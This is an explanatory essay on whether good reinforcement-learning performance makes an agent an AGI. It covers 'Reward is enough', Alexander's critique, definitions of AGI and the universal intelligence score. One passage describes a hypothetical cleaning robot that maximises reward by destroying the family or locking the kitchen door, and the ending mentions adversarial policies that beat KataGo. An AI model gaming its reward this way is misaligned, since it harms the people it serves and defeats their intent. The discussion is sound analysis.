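# Does performing well in reinforcement learning environments make an agent an artificial general intelligence?

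## Environments, agents and the question about AGI

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. RL programs have beaten world champions at the board game Go and the video game Dota 2. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term for a machine whose mental abilities are about as broad as a person's.

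Silver, Singh and colleagues raised the question of whether success at RL would amount to AGI in *Reward is enough* (2021), where they conjectured that powerful RL agents could constitute a solution to AGI. Samuel Allen Alexander replied in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?* (2021) that before anyone draws that conclusion, someone should show that RL agents can learn to design RL agents.

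### Agents and environments

Silver and colleagues describe RL only semi-formally. Alexander gives a precise version, adapted from the work of Marcus Hutter, a theorist of machine intelligence. It starts with a finite set of observations and a finite set of actions, each with at least two members. A *percept* is a pair (o, r), where o is an observation and r is a real-valued reward. A *history* is the alternating list of all percepts and actions so far.

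An RL environment is a function μ that takes a history ending in an action and returns the next percept. An RL agent is a function π that takes a history ending in a percept and returns the next action. Once someone connects the two, they generate an endless sequence:

p₀ = μ(empty history), a₀ = π(p₀), p₁ = μ(p₀, a₀), a₁ = π(p₀, a₀, p₁), and so on.

The reward in p₀ means nothing, since the agent has not yet acted. After that, both functions receive the whole history at every turn. A reward can therefore depend on something the agent did a million turns earlier, and the agent can base its next action on anything that has happened to it.

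Alexander's first example is an environment that sets arithmetic questions. The only observations are 0 and 1, and so are the only actions, so the environment and the agent must both write everything in binary. At eight digits a character, the question "What is 1 + 1?" takes 112 turns to transmit. The agent must still output a digit on each of those turns, because the definition requires an action every time, but the environment ignores these digits and gives a reward of 0. The agent then spells out its answer while the environment sends dummy observations and more rewards of 0. The first reward that carries information comes when the answer is complete, and it is +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong.

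At first the agent knows none of this. It answers 1 + 1 with "ygHw" and gets a reward of −1, then answers 5 + 2 with "JpX" and gets −1 again. Millions of turns later, it happens to answer "3" to 2 + 1 and receives its first +1. After billions more turns, it routinely answers "9" to 6 + 3. The interaction never ends, and even a competent agent occasionally gives a wrong answer on purpose, in case another reply earns a higher reward.

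The details of the definition matter little. Alexander notes that one could let agents and environments behave randomly, require them to be computable, or make the sets of observations and actions infinite. In working software, the agent usually receives only the latest observation, but it updates an internal memory, so its actions still depend indirectly on the whole history. Alexander's definition differs more substantially from that of Silver and colleagues. Their agent has limited capacity and runs in real time, so a lion could attack while it is deciding whether to run, whereas Alexander's agent can use any finite amount of computation on each action.

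### Chess and backgammon as environments

Alexander turns chess into an environment by replacing the arithmetic questions with pictures of a chessboard and letting the actions encode moves. The environment makes the opponent's moves and may penalize attempts at illegal moves. The reward for every legal move is 0 until the game ends, when it is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The board then returns to its starting position and a new game begins within the same history. To collect much reward over the long run, an agent has to learn chess, working out the rules from the rewards and observations alone.

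Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, held that two-player games do not fit the established framework, because success in a game means doing well against the best possible adversary, whereas RL measures reward in a fixed environment. Silver and colleagues deal with this by counting every other player as part of the environment. On that view, chess is a family of environments, one for each opponent, and a good score against a weak opponent is weak evidence of a good score against a strong one.

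Backgammon adds dice. Alexander's basic definition has no room for chance, but his random variants do, and a pseudo-random number generator would serve as well (his arithmetic environment already uses one to pick its questions). Koyamada, Okano and colleagues (2023), in *Pgx*, a library of board games for RL research, put both games behind the same programming interface:

| | Chess | Backgammon |
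|---|---|---|
| What the agent observes | an 8 × 8 × 119 array | 34 numbers |
| Number of possible actions | 4,672 | 156 |
| Chance | none | two dice each turn |
| Payoff at the end of a game | +1, 0 or −1 | 1, 2 or 3 points for the winner |

The chess array records the last eight positions and details such as castling rights. The 34 backgammon numbers give the number of checkers on each of the board's 24 points, on the bar and off the board, as well as the dice still to play. A backgammon win counts double if the loser has not taken any checkers off, and triple if the loser also has a checker on the bar or in the winner's home area. An agent that maximises reward will therefore sometimes risk a safe single win for the chance of a double one. Kaelbling and her co-authors note that every game of backgammon ends in finite time, however badly the players play, so informative rewards come fairly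 often.

The same learner can face either game because the definition of an agent does not mention boards, pieces or dice. If the designer encodes both games in binary digits, as in the arithmetic example, they share the same set of observations and the same set of actions, so the same function π fits both. Alexander also says that a *good* agent would learn either game, since it does not rely on built-in knowledge of a particular environment. This is an empirical claim that the formalism does not guarantee, and the evidence is mixed. Silver and colleagues report that the method behind AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 or −1 at the end of each game, also worked for chess and the Japanese game shogi. But TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the 1990s, used features of backgammon positions that its designer had crafted by hand.

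### The learner and the trained policy

In Alexander's formalism, a learning agent is a fixed function π. Only the history it takes as input grows with each turn. Learning means that past rewards affect later actions.

Many systems that people call RL agents do not learn in this sense. Alexander gives the example of a camera controller. Engineers train an agent once, at great expense, on a supercomputer, then copy the resulting model, usually a neural network with fixed weights, onto cheap computers that each run a camera. The copies respond to observations, but they receive no rewards and have no mechanism for using them. The fixed behaviour that remains when learning is off is a *trained policy*. Alexander says that the model is not the RL agent, and that practitioners who call it one are harmlessly abusing language.

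However, the trained policy does count as an agent under Alexander's own definition, because a function of the history can ignore the rewards in it. One of the agents he mentions always takes action 0. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, accept this consequence and see "no real distinction between an agent and a policy". They instead define learning relative to a set of basic behaviours, such as those produced by every possible setting of a neural network's weights. A *learning rule* picks one member of the set after each new experience, as gradient descent does when it adjusts the weights. The agent has stopped learning, relative to that set, once it settles on one member and behaves like it from then on. They also prove that any agent can be described as searching through such a set, and that infinitely many sets would work. Whether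 an agent is still learning therefore depends partly on the set chosen to describe it.

In practice, the line between training and deployment is usually clear enough, because developers decide when learning stops. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call the usual procedure "train-then-fix". TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself and competed with its learning switched off, and the Go program AlphaGo likewise held its policy fixed after training. Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code to programmers, is an exception, as it learns from its users' reactions and is redeployed every hour and a half to two hours. Further learning would not always help an agent. The best checkers program has provably solved the game, so its results cannot improve.

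"An agent that performs well" can thus mean a trained policy whose fixed behaviour earns high reward from the first move. It can also mean a learner that earns high reward over its whole career, counting its early mistakes, or at least does so eventually. For example, a network trained on the Pgx version of chess expects an 8 × 8 × 119 array and chooses among 4,672 moves, so it cannot play backgammon, where the input is 34 numbers. The learning method that produced it could start again on backgammon with a fresh network, play badly at first, and improve. At chess, though, the trained network would beat any network that the same method had only just begun to train. Silver and colleagues have the learner in mind, since their conjecture concerns an agent that can "continually adjust its behaviour" to improve its reward.

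### Two definitions of AGI

The term AGI still has no agreed meaning. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used it in 1997, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) offer a useful working definition in *From AGI to ASI*, a study of what might follow AGI. They define AGI as a system that performs at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Such a system need not match experts, and it can fall below the median on some tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things already. A formal scale underlies this informal definition. It is the universal intelligence score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable environments.

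Under this definition, whether a system is an AGI depends on what it can do. A Go program fails however strong it is, because Go is one task. A trained policy that no longer learns could pass if it reached the median on enough tasks. That would be harder without learning, because some cognitive tasks consist of learning something. Burnell and colleagues include learning among ten faculties for comparing a system with people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at a well-educated adult and gives a tenth of its marks for long-term storage of new information, a component on which GPT-5 scored zero in 2025. Only a score of 100% counts as AGI on this scale, so a system that retains nothing new can score at most 90% and does not qualify. The same system might still qualify under the looser wording of Genewein and colleagues.

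The rival definition, in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), is that AGI is the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that started out knowing nothing but learned chess, bookkeeping and Portuguese as fast as people do would count as an AGI even before it could do any of them. A trained policy that had a thousand skills but couldn't learn another would not count. The foundation's benchmark tests efficiency by putting the player in an unfamiliar game without instructions and comparing the number of actions it needs with a human baseline. Alexander's arithmetic agent, which needs billions of turns to master sums, would do very badly by this standard even though it eventually answers correctly.

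Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort definitions of AGI by the same distinction, whether the machine must be able to *do* tasks out of the box or *learn* them. They prefer definitions based on learning because speed of adaptation can be measured, while a definition based on performance requires an ever longer list of tests. Genewein and colleagues give a related warning about comparing language models with the theoretical agent that would achieve the highest universal intelligence score. That agent is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training procedure rather than with a trained model, which has already learned from data.

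The definition therefore affects which kind of good performance could be evidence of AGI. A trained policy that scores well on many tasks is a candidate under the first definition, but it fails the second if it cannot learn anything new. A slow learner fails the second definition because it is inefficient, but with enough training it may produce a policy that meets the first.

### Three claims

Discussions of RL and AGI involve three separate claims:

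- The sufficiency claim: an agent that performs well in RL environments is an AGI.
- The participation claim: an AGI must be able to take part in RL environments, which means acting in them by their rules, whatever the score.
- The proficiency claim: an AGI must perform well in RL environments, which means earning high reward by some stated standard.

The proficiency claim is the converse of the sufficiency claim, so the truth of one does not settle the truth of the other. For example, anyone who swims the English Channel is physically fit, so swimming well is sufficient for fitness. But many fit runners have never learned to swim, so fitness requires neither swimming well nor being able to swim at all. In this example, the counterpart of the sufficiency claim is true and the counterparts of the other two claims are false.

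For lifeguards, by contrast, swimming well is necessary but not sufficient, since a club champion who knows no first aid is not a lifeguard. A navy might require every recruit to swim a length, however slowly, in which case being able to swim is necessary but swimming well is not. The only entailment among the three claims is that if an AGI must perform well, it must also be able to take part, just as a person must be able to swim in order to swim well.

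Alexander distinguishes between the last two claims. He grants that an AGI should be able to act in RL environments, as people can, but denies that a good score follows from this alone. If a machine of broadly human ability kept losing at backgammon, that would count against the proficiency claim, at least for that game, but not against the other two.

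## The argument that performing well is enough for AGI

The case for the sufficiency claim starts from the observation that an animal needs many abilities to meet one basic need. To avoid hunger, a squirrel must tell good nuts from bad ones, remember where it buried them, and bluff about the location so that rivals do not steal them. It has no separate goal of remembering or bluffing, but it must do both to eat. Silver and colleagues extend this account, hypothesising that perception, language and every other part of intelligence "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward".

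### The hypothesis and the conjecture

Silver and colleagues hold that abilities appear as by-products of pursuing a reward for something else. Suppose an agent receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect a great many, it may have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help, and eventually quarry new pebbles or set up a company. Their claim is stronger than the claim that a designer can produce many abilities by rewarding them directly, for example by giving an agent a point for every object it names correctly.

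They explain other abilities in the same way. In perception, mistaking a crocodile for a log is more dangerous for a swimmer than for a walker, so an agent that maximises reward learns when accuracy matters. Language increases reward because an agent that understands a warning can avoid harm, and one that can negotiate may obtain food. A fruit-eating animal has to generalise from old experience because it meets new trees every day and may also face injury or drought. General intelligence is their last and most ambitious case. They argue that a single life in a rich world involves so many subgoals, such as foraging, fighting and fleeing, that maximising one reward would require the flexibility to achieve all of them.

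This hypothesis covers anything that maximises reward, however it came to do so. Silver and colleagues separately conjecture that powerful RL agents in complex environments will in practice develop sophisticated intelligence. They argue that an agent that can keep adjusting its behaviour to improve its reward must eventually produce any ability that its environment repeatedly requires. They do not guarantee how much experience this would take, and they grant that one could construct environments in which learning fails. Their examples of success are board games, Atari video games and robotic gripping, all of which they call far narrower than the environments of natural intelligence. Lecture slides from McGill University, based on their paper, call it a thought experiment and add that most environments in RL research are not rich enough.

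Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, disputes the inference that an agent maximising a reward will develop the abilities said to serve it. One of the original examples is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. The robot would supposedly need language to predict mess from conversation and social intelligence to encourage children to make less of it. Glukhov replies that the robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets and the family. To prevent this, a designer would have to impose constraints from outside.

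A robot that could overpower a family would still need perception and planning, so this example shows that the robot would be dangerous more clearly than it shows that it would be unintelligent. A robot that locked the kitchen door is a better counterexample, because it would keep the kitchen spotless with hardly any abilities. A reward leads to an ability only if the agent has no easier way to earn the reward.

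Silver and Sutton restate the idea more cautiously in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), where they mention "an argument" that optimising a single reward very effectively may be enough for broadly capable intelligence. Their additions mostly concern the environment and the reward. They expect future agents to learn from one stream of experience that lasts for years, and to act through sensors and computer interfaces as well as text. Rewards would come from measured consequences, such as a pupil's exam results, instead of an expert's advance opinion of the teaching. Agents would also plan by predicting the effects of their actions.

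Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a single fixed reward seems unsuitable for an assistant that has to fulfil many different wishes. They propose a reward function that adapts to each user's goals and feedback. In the kitchen example, the owner would complain about the locked door and the reward would fall. This makes human judgement part of the reward, which they say the original hypothesis allows.

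They also acknowledge that RL agents mastered Go, poker and the video game StarCraft II but "did not leap the gap" from simulations with precise rewards to open-ended problems in the real world. One of their newer examples is AlphaProof, a program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more through RL, so its success does not show what reward can do without human data. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is attempting a closer test of that. Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, says in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company trains agents with no pre-training and no human data.

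### Three premises

Neither paper sets out the inference from good performance to AGI step by step. One valid version has three premises:

1. An agent that performs well in RL environments overall performs well in each one that matters.
2. One can pose every task within human reach as an RL environment.
3. Whatever does well at every such task is an AGI.

It follows that an agent that performs well in RL environments is an AGI.

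By premise 2, someone can turn the task of drawing up a weekly rota for a hospital ward into an RL environment. The observations describe the nurses' contracts and requests, the actions specify a rota, and better rotas earn higher rewards. Suppose an agent performs well in RL environments overall. The rota environment matters because it represents a human task, so by premise 1 the agent performs well in it and draws up good rotas. The same reasoning applies to translating a letter, proving a theorem and every other task humans can do, so by premise 3 the agent is an AGI.

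Different evidence would count against each premise. An agent that performed excellently overall but drew up hopeless rotas would be a counterexample to premise 1, and an average over many environments could hide such a failure. Alexander complains that Silver and his co-authors never say what makes an agent "sufficiently powerful", and nobody can test premise 1 without such a standard. If performing well meant doing well in every environment, the premise would be true by definition, but perhaps no agent would meet the standard.

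Premise 2 fails if there is a human task for which no reward ranks better work above worse. For example, the nurses might care about fairness in a way that no number can represent, and an agent could then earn the top reward with rotas they detest. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) report in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the usual kind of reward function can represent a goal only if the goal meets exact conditions, and that some plausible goals don't meet them.

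Premise 3 depends partly on the definition of AGI, so experiments alone cannot refute it. If an AGI is a system that performs at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, the premise is true almost by definition, provided that "does well" means at least reaching the median. But if an AGI must learn any skill as efficiently as a human, the premise looks false, because an agent might do every existing task after billions of rounds of practice and still learn a new one far more slowly than a person. A defender could reply that learning an unfamiliar job within a week is itself a human task. That answers the objection to premise 3, but premises 1 and 2 must then also cover speed of learning.

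Silver and colleagues instead imagine one agent in one rich environment, which avoids the problem of averaging over many environments. However, that environment must then require every human ability, and often enough for the agent to learn it. The human world does not obviously do this for any single inhabitant. Many people live well without proving a theorem or drawing up a rota, and an agent could likewise earn high reward while lacking abilities that other people have. Silver and colleagues accept that different rewards and environments may lead to distinct forms of intelligence with "incomparable" sets of abilities. Some of these forms of intelligence might fall below the human median on many tasks.

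### From six abilities to all of them

Alexander reads the paper as an inductive argument. He lists six claims, namely that reward is enough for knowledge and learning, perception, social intelligence, language, generalisation, and imitation. He takes the paper to conclude from these that reward is enough for every task that human intelligence can accomplish.

A finite list like this cannot settle the question, because nobody has a complete inventory of human abilities to check it against, and a critic can always name another one. Alexander names the ability to design RL agents. The entries are also weaker evidence than the observations in an ordinary induction, because for most of them the paper explains why an agent would benefit from the ability but does not describe an agent that acquired it from reward alone. *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), an essay on the technology site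 TechTalks, objects that the paper repeatedly infers that reward is enough from solutions that are merely consistent with that idea.

The best defence of the paper is that its reasoning applies to any ability, including those nobody has thought to list. If an agent could earn more reward with an ability than without it, then an agent that lacks it is not maximising reward. An agent that does maximise reward must therefore have that ability, or something that serves equally well. Silver and colleagues invite readers to try the same reasoning on memory, imagination, common sense and creativity. On this reading, the six abilities in Alexander's list are illustrations, chosen partly because some of them seem hard to explain through reward. The list also leaves out the paper's discussion of general intelligence, where Silver and colleagues argue for breadth directly.

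This reply fits the text and addresses the objection that the argument is only an induction. Strictly, though, it holds only for perfect maximisers. An agent that performs well may lack the abilities that contribute least to its reward. If an ability accounts for 1% of the available reward, an agent can collect 99% without it. How close real agents come to the maximum, and what they miss, are empirical questions that a defender of the argument has to answer with examples.

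Herbert Roitblat, a data scientist, said in TechTalks' *DeepMind scientists* that trial and error might be enough if there were no time constraints, but that otherwise it resembles monkeys typing at random for an infinite time. He added that RL cannot begin until someone specifies the possible actions and the reward, and that specifying these is the problem of general intelligence.

### Whether people are already RL agents

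If people are already RL agents and the world is their environment, the argument doesn't seem to need a list of abilities, because human intelligence would itself be an example of what RL agents can do. Alexander calls this the *organic* sense in which humans might be RL agents. A person's observations would be all their sensory inputs, and their rewards would be physical states such as pleasure and pain. In his *synthetic* sense, a person sits down and plays through RL environments. He says the organic view would make the conjecture trivially true, but he gives three reasons to doubt it.

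Silver and colleagues define the environment as everything outside the decision-making entity, including the agent's body. The brain and nerves are parts of the body, so if a person is their body, nothing remains to be the agent. Alexander concludes that the organic view seems to need a controversial dualism, in which a person is something more than their body.

A defender can avoid dualism by drawing the boundary between agent and environment inside the body. The squirrel example already does this, since the brain makes the decisions and the rest of the body sends it sensations and receives its commands. But pleasure and pain also depend on the brain, so part of the brain would have to count as environment. It is unclear which part, and Abel and colleagues list the boundary among the topics the field still has to study.

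Another, weaker objection is that the RL framework usually has one agent, whereas billions of people share the world. Alexander himself mentions that each person could have a separate environment, consisting of reality from that person's point of view. Other people would then be part of that environment, just as a chess opponent is part of a player's environment.

The last objection is about timing. When someone touches a hot stove, the punishment might arrive at the moment of contact, when the signal reaches the brain, or after the brain has interpreted it. Each choice gives a different environment. The right one depends on where the environment ends and the agent begins, so this objection is largely the same as the one about the body.

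Alexander accepts that it is often useful to treat people as RL agents. He compares this to how scientists often speak as if the universe obeyed Newton's laws, although they know the laws are only approximately true. If the laws were literally true, one might conclude at once that a computer could in principle calculate everything that happens. Because they are not, that conclusion needs a different argument. In the same way, he says, strong RL agents would have to be AGIs if the human world were literally an RL environment, but an approximate resemblance does not establish this. The comparison also applies to the list of abilities, since Newton's laws passed many tests before physicists found experiments that contradicted them.

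Newton's laws are inexact, but engineers can rely on them to build bridges because physicists know where they break down, mainly at very high speeds and very small scales. Nobody has mapped the limits of the RL model of a person in this way, so it can't be defended on the same grounds. Some of the model's resemblance to people is also there by design. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) notes that correspondences with reward processes in animals motivated the RL framework.

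Even if the organic view were literally true, it would show only that some RL agents have general intelligence, which is less than Alexander grants. The sufficiency claim is about every agent that performs well. Suppose pleasure is the reward and someone invents a harmless drug that causes permanent bliss. A person who did nothing but take it could get more reward than a brilliant chemist, despite having far fewer abilities.

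### Evolution as reinforcement learning

A similar argument appeals to evolution. Silver and colleagues suggest that reproductive success is one possible reward signal that could have led to natural intelligence. If natural selection is a form of RL, RL has already produced general intelligence.

Alexander objects that natural selection involves no actual rewards. Random mutations arise, harmful ones tend to disappear, and beneficial ones tend to spread. Offspring are a reward only in a figurative sense. A reward of +1 for each child would not measure fitness, because an organism whose many children are all unfit is not fit itself. Its fitness depends on its children's fitness, which depends on that of their own children, and so on.

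Alexander illustrates this with a mutation that makes an organism both more fertile and more sensitive to heat. For many generations, the mutant's descendants multiply faster than their rivals. Then a heat wave wipes them out, so the original mutant was not fitter after all. He doubts there is a canonical way to reduce such a history to one number, and he finds turning that number into a reward signal even less realistic.

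A defender can reply to the first point that a process may work like RL without anyone handing out rewards. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, observe that RL makes an action more likely when its estimated value is higher, while natural selection makes a strategy more common when its fitness is higher. Both processes can take the form of the replicator equation:

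dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

For selection, xᵢ is the share of the population that has trait i, fᵢ is the fitness of that trait, and f̄ is the average fitness. For learning, xᵢ is the probability of action i, fᵢ is the payoff of that action, and f̄ is the average payoff. If 10% of a population has a trait whose fitness is 0.5 above the average, its share is growing by 5 percentage points per unit of time.

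The parallel creates a problem for the defender, because in evolution the population learns, and an individual person is more like one of the options that the population tries. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes the underlying difficulty explicit by arguing that evolutionary theory alone cannot settle what an agent is. Silver and colleagues divide the explanation in two. Selection may account for the brain that a baby is born with, and learning from an internal reward may account for what the adult can do. The second half depends on the organic view of people.

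To account for the heat-sensitive mutant, the reward must depend on more than the number of children. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) defines such a reward. At each time step, a living agent's reward is the fraction of its genes that each living agent shares, summed over all living agents. When the agent dies, it receives a final reward for the copies of its genes that survive it. Copies count for less at later time steps, because each step multiplies their value by a discount factor γ below 1. If a heat wave wipes out the descendants, the reward for all later steps is lost.

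Whether this ranks the mutant correctly depends on γ. Suppose the mutant leaves 20 complete copies of its genes for 100 steps and none after that, while a hardier rival leaves 10 copies forever. With γ = 0.99, the mutant's final reward is about 1,268 and the rival's is 1,000. With γ = 0.999, the mutant gets about 1,904 and the rival 10,000. Changing γ reverses the ranking, and there is no obvious biological basis for choosing its value, so Alexander's doubt about a canonical measure remains.

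For future work, Abrantes and colleagues also propose a reward based on the logarithm of the growth in gene copies. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no amount of earlier growth could make up for extinction. This reward would rank the mutant below any rival whose line survives, but it could not rank two lines that both eventually die out.

They tested their first reward in a simulated grid world where agents gather food, attack each other and reproduce. The agents learned to survive, then to reproduce, and later to recognise and spare their relatives. Eventually, old, infertile agents let younger relatives eat them. The philosopher Patricia Churchland told TechTalks that *Reward is enough* paid too little attention to attachment, which leads animals to risk their lives for their young. She suggested extending the reward to "me-and-mine", and a reward that counts shared genes does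 roughly this. But Abrantes and colleagues stress that their reward comes from outside the agents and is possible only in a simulation. The experiment shows that RL can imitate some results of selection, but not that selection in nature is RL.

Suppose, though, that evolution is RL with reproductive success as its reward. Glukhov points out that plants are then the most successful organisms on Earth by biomass, with bacteria a distant second. Neither has anything like general intelligence, so both would be counterexamples to the claim that performing well is enough. A defender could answer that an organism's body is part of its environment. An oak cannot run or climb, so it has little use for a squirrel's memory and planning, and the two face different environments even in the same wood. If so, a rich environment must include a suitable body as well as complex surroundings, and reproductive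 success in nature is not enough to produce general intelligence.

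## What counts as performing well

Premise 1 is that if an agent performs well in RL environments overall, it performs well in each one that matters. Testing this requires a way to combine results from many environments into a single verdict. The best-known proposal is the universal intelligence score, which Legg and Hutter (2007) defined in *Universal Intelligence*.

### The universal intelligence score

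Legg and Hutter begin with an informal definition: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ. It lies between 0 and 1, because Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program for the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a small K, since a short loop prints it, while a typical random string of that length has no program much shorter than itself.

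Each extra bit of K halves an environment's weight. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones by appeal to Occam's razor. Intelligence tests also favour simple answers. A person who continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 is marked correct, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4 and gives 58 for k = 5.

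A theoretical agent that Hutter named AIXI has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment it might be in and gives each a starting probability based on 2^(−K). After every percept, it updates these probabilities and then takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No program can compute K in general, so nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score.

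The weights can produce odd rankings. Suppose there are only four environments, and two agents earn the following rewards in them:

| K | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 12 | about 0.00024 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | | about 0.394 | about 0.350 |

Agent A ranks higher than B, although A fails the complex task completely and B does it perfectly. To overtake A, B would need a perfect score in 180 environments with K = 12 where A scored zero. The tasks people care about are far more complex than these environments. A program for the hospital rota, with its contracts and requests, would surely be thousands of bits long, so its weight would be below 2^(−1000), which is too small to affect any comparison.

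Legg and Hutter accept that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played world-class chess, would get a very low score on their measure. It would rank below a crude program that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation, because that program picks up simple regularities in almost any environment, while Deep Blue only plays chess. This ranking seems right for a measure of generality, but the same arithmetic allows an agent with a high score to be hopeless at chess.

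Premise 1 might hold if performing well meant performing almost perfectly. An agent's shortfall in an environment is the difference between the most that any agent could earn there and what this agent earns. If ε is the weighted sum of its shortfalls, its shortfall in an environment of complexity K is at most ε × 2^K. When K = 12 and the maximum reward is 1, this bound guarantees the agent at least half that reward only if ε is below about 0.00012.

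No agent can have an arbitrarily small ε, because some simple environments reward opposite actions. One might give a reward of 1 if the agent's first action is 0 and nothing otherwise, while another gives a reward of 1 only if the first action is 1. If the shortest program for each has eight bits, every agent has an ε of at least 2^(−8), and the guarantee is empty for any environment with K of 8 or more. Even AIXI does not do best everywhere. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car. Nobody would want to ride in one driven by AIXI, because it starts without the knowledge of roads that a specialised system has.

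Alexander points out that an agent can do well in aggregate without doing well in a particular environment, just as a candidate can win a high percentage of the votes without winning a particular person's vote. He has in mind an environment that rewards an agent for designing other RL agents. If good aggregate performance guaranteed success there, he says, the conjecture of Silver and his co-authors would in a sense be trivially true.

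### The choice of reference machine

Another problem with the score is that a program's length depends on the programming language. In the theory, a language corresponds to a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and the machine used to measure K is called the *reference machine*. Changing the reference machine changes K by at most a constant, because one machine can run another's programs through an interpreter of fixed length. But the weight depends exponentially on K, so a difference of 20 bits changes the weight by a factor of about a million.

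In the example above, suppose another language has a one-bit command for the complex environment and needs one extra bit for each of the other three. The weights become 0.5 for the formerly complex environment and 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.03125 for the rest. Agent A now scores about 0.197 and agent B 0.675, although neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that such reversals can be almost total, and they call the score "entirely subjective". In one of their constructions, an agent whose first action is α gets the maximum reward forever, and an agent whose first action is β gets none. They then choose the weights so that this environment counts for 99.9% of the score. Any agent that starts with α scores above 0.999 and any agent that starts with β scores below 0.001, whatever else it can do. The same method makes AIXI score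 close to 0 on a scale where the best agent scores close to 1. For any computable policy, including one that does nothing, some choice of machine gives it a score very close to the maximum.

A bad reference machine can also ruin AIXI's own behaviour, because AIXI takes its starting beliefs from it. Leike and Hutter describe a *dogmatic prior*, under which AIXI is nearly certain that any departure from some fixed routine will end all rewards forever. It never tests this belief as long as the routine brings in reasonable rewards. In a task that rewards the correct prediction of binary digits, such an AIXI could stick to a routine that gets a third of them right, which is worse than guessing. The choice of machine matters less when an agent only predicts and doesn't act. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that changing the machine then alters the number of errors only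 by a constant, provided the sequence is computable.

These machines are contrived, as Leike and Hutter acknowledge. In 2007, Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent agents, and they may be right. But it is hard to say what makes a machine simple or natural. One researcher let universal machines simulate one another and looked for a stable distribution over them, but none exists. Another proposal is to allow only machines that need a short interpreter on some trusted machine, but Leike and Hutter point out that someone must then choose the trusted machine.

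Weighting all environments equally would avoid the choice, but it would also erase the differences between agents' scores. For example, there are four environments in which an agent chooses once between two actions that each give a reward of 0 or 1. Each action gives a reward of 1 in exactly two of them, so every agent averages 0.5. Results like this are called no-free-lunch theorems.

Leike and Hutter prove a related result that does not involve averaging. An agent is *Pareto optimal* if no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. When all computable environments are included, every agent is Pareto optimal, even one that always takes action 0. Any superior rival would have to act differently from the original agent at some point. But some computable environment leads both agents to that point, then gives maximum reward forever for the original agent's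 choice and no reward for any other. Ranking one agent above another overall therefore requires a judgement about which environments matter more.

### Restricting the tasks to human ones

Genewein and colleagues accept that judgement. They say that if the class of all computable tasks is too broad, one can restrict it to tasks of current and future human interest, or keep the whole class and give those tasks more weight. Changing the reference machine is one way to change the weights, so the dependence on that machine, which troubled Leike and Hutter, becomes a way to adjust the measure.

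Under a strict restriction, AIXI loses many of its optimality guarantees, as Genewein and colleagues concede, and the restriction brings in strong assumptions about which tasks matter. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that was not tied to any species or culture, and a strict restriction gives up that neutrality. It also requires someone to decide what people will be interested in later.

The sufficiency claim has an even bigger problem. If performing well means doing well at the tasks people care about, then saying that an agent that performs well is an AGI comes close to repeating the definition of AGI. Averaging over a restricted set of tasks doesn't establish premise 1 either. If a thousand human tasks have equal weight, an agent that fails completely at hospital rotas loses only 0.001 from its average score.

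Genewein and colleagues also reply that AIXI should be compared with a training method rather than a trained model. They would judge both by average reward over a lifetime of learning, and would compare a trained model only with an AIXI that has already received the same training data. A specialised method may still win on a particular benchmark, but they say that AIXI must eventually outperform it as the set of tasks grows broader.

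This largely answers the objection about the self-driving car, because an AIXI given the same driving data would have learned about roads. But the comparison doesn't evaluate a particular trained policy, which is what a hospital would use. A training method with an excellent lifetime average can still produce a policy that hasn't learned to draw up a rota.

### Average and worst cases in Go

If each opponent counts as a separate environment, a game program can perform very well on average and still fail in some environments. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports such failures in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and with enough search it is far stronger than any human.

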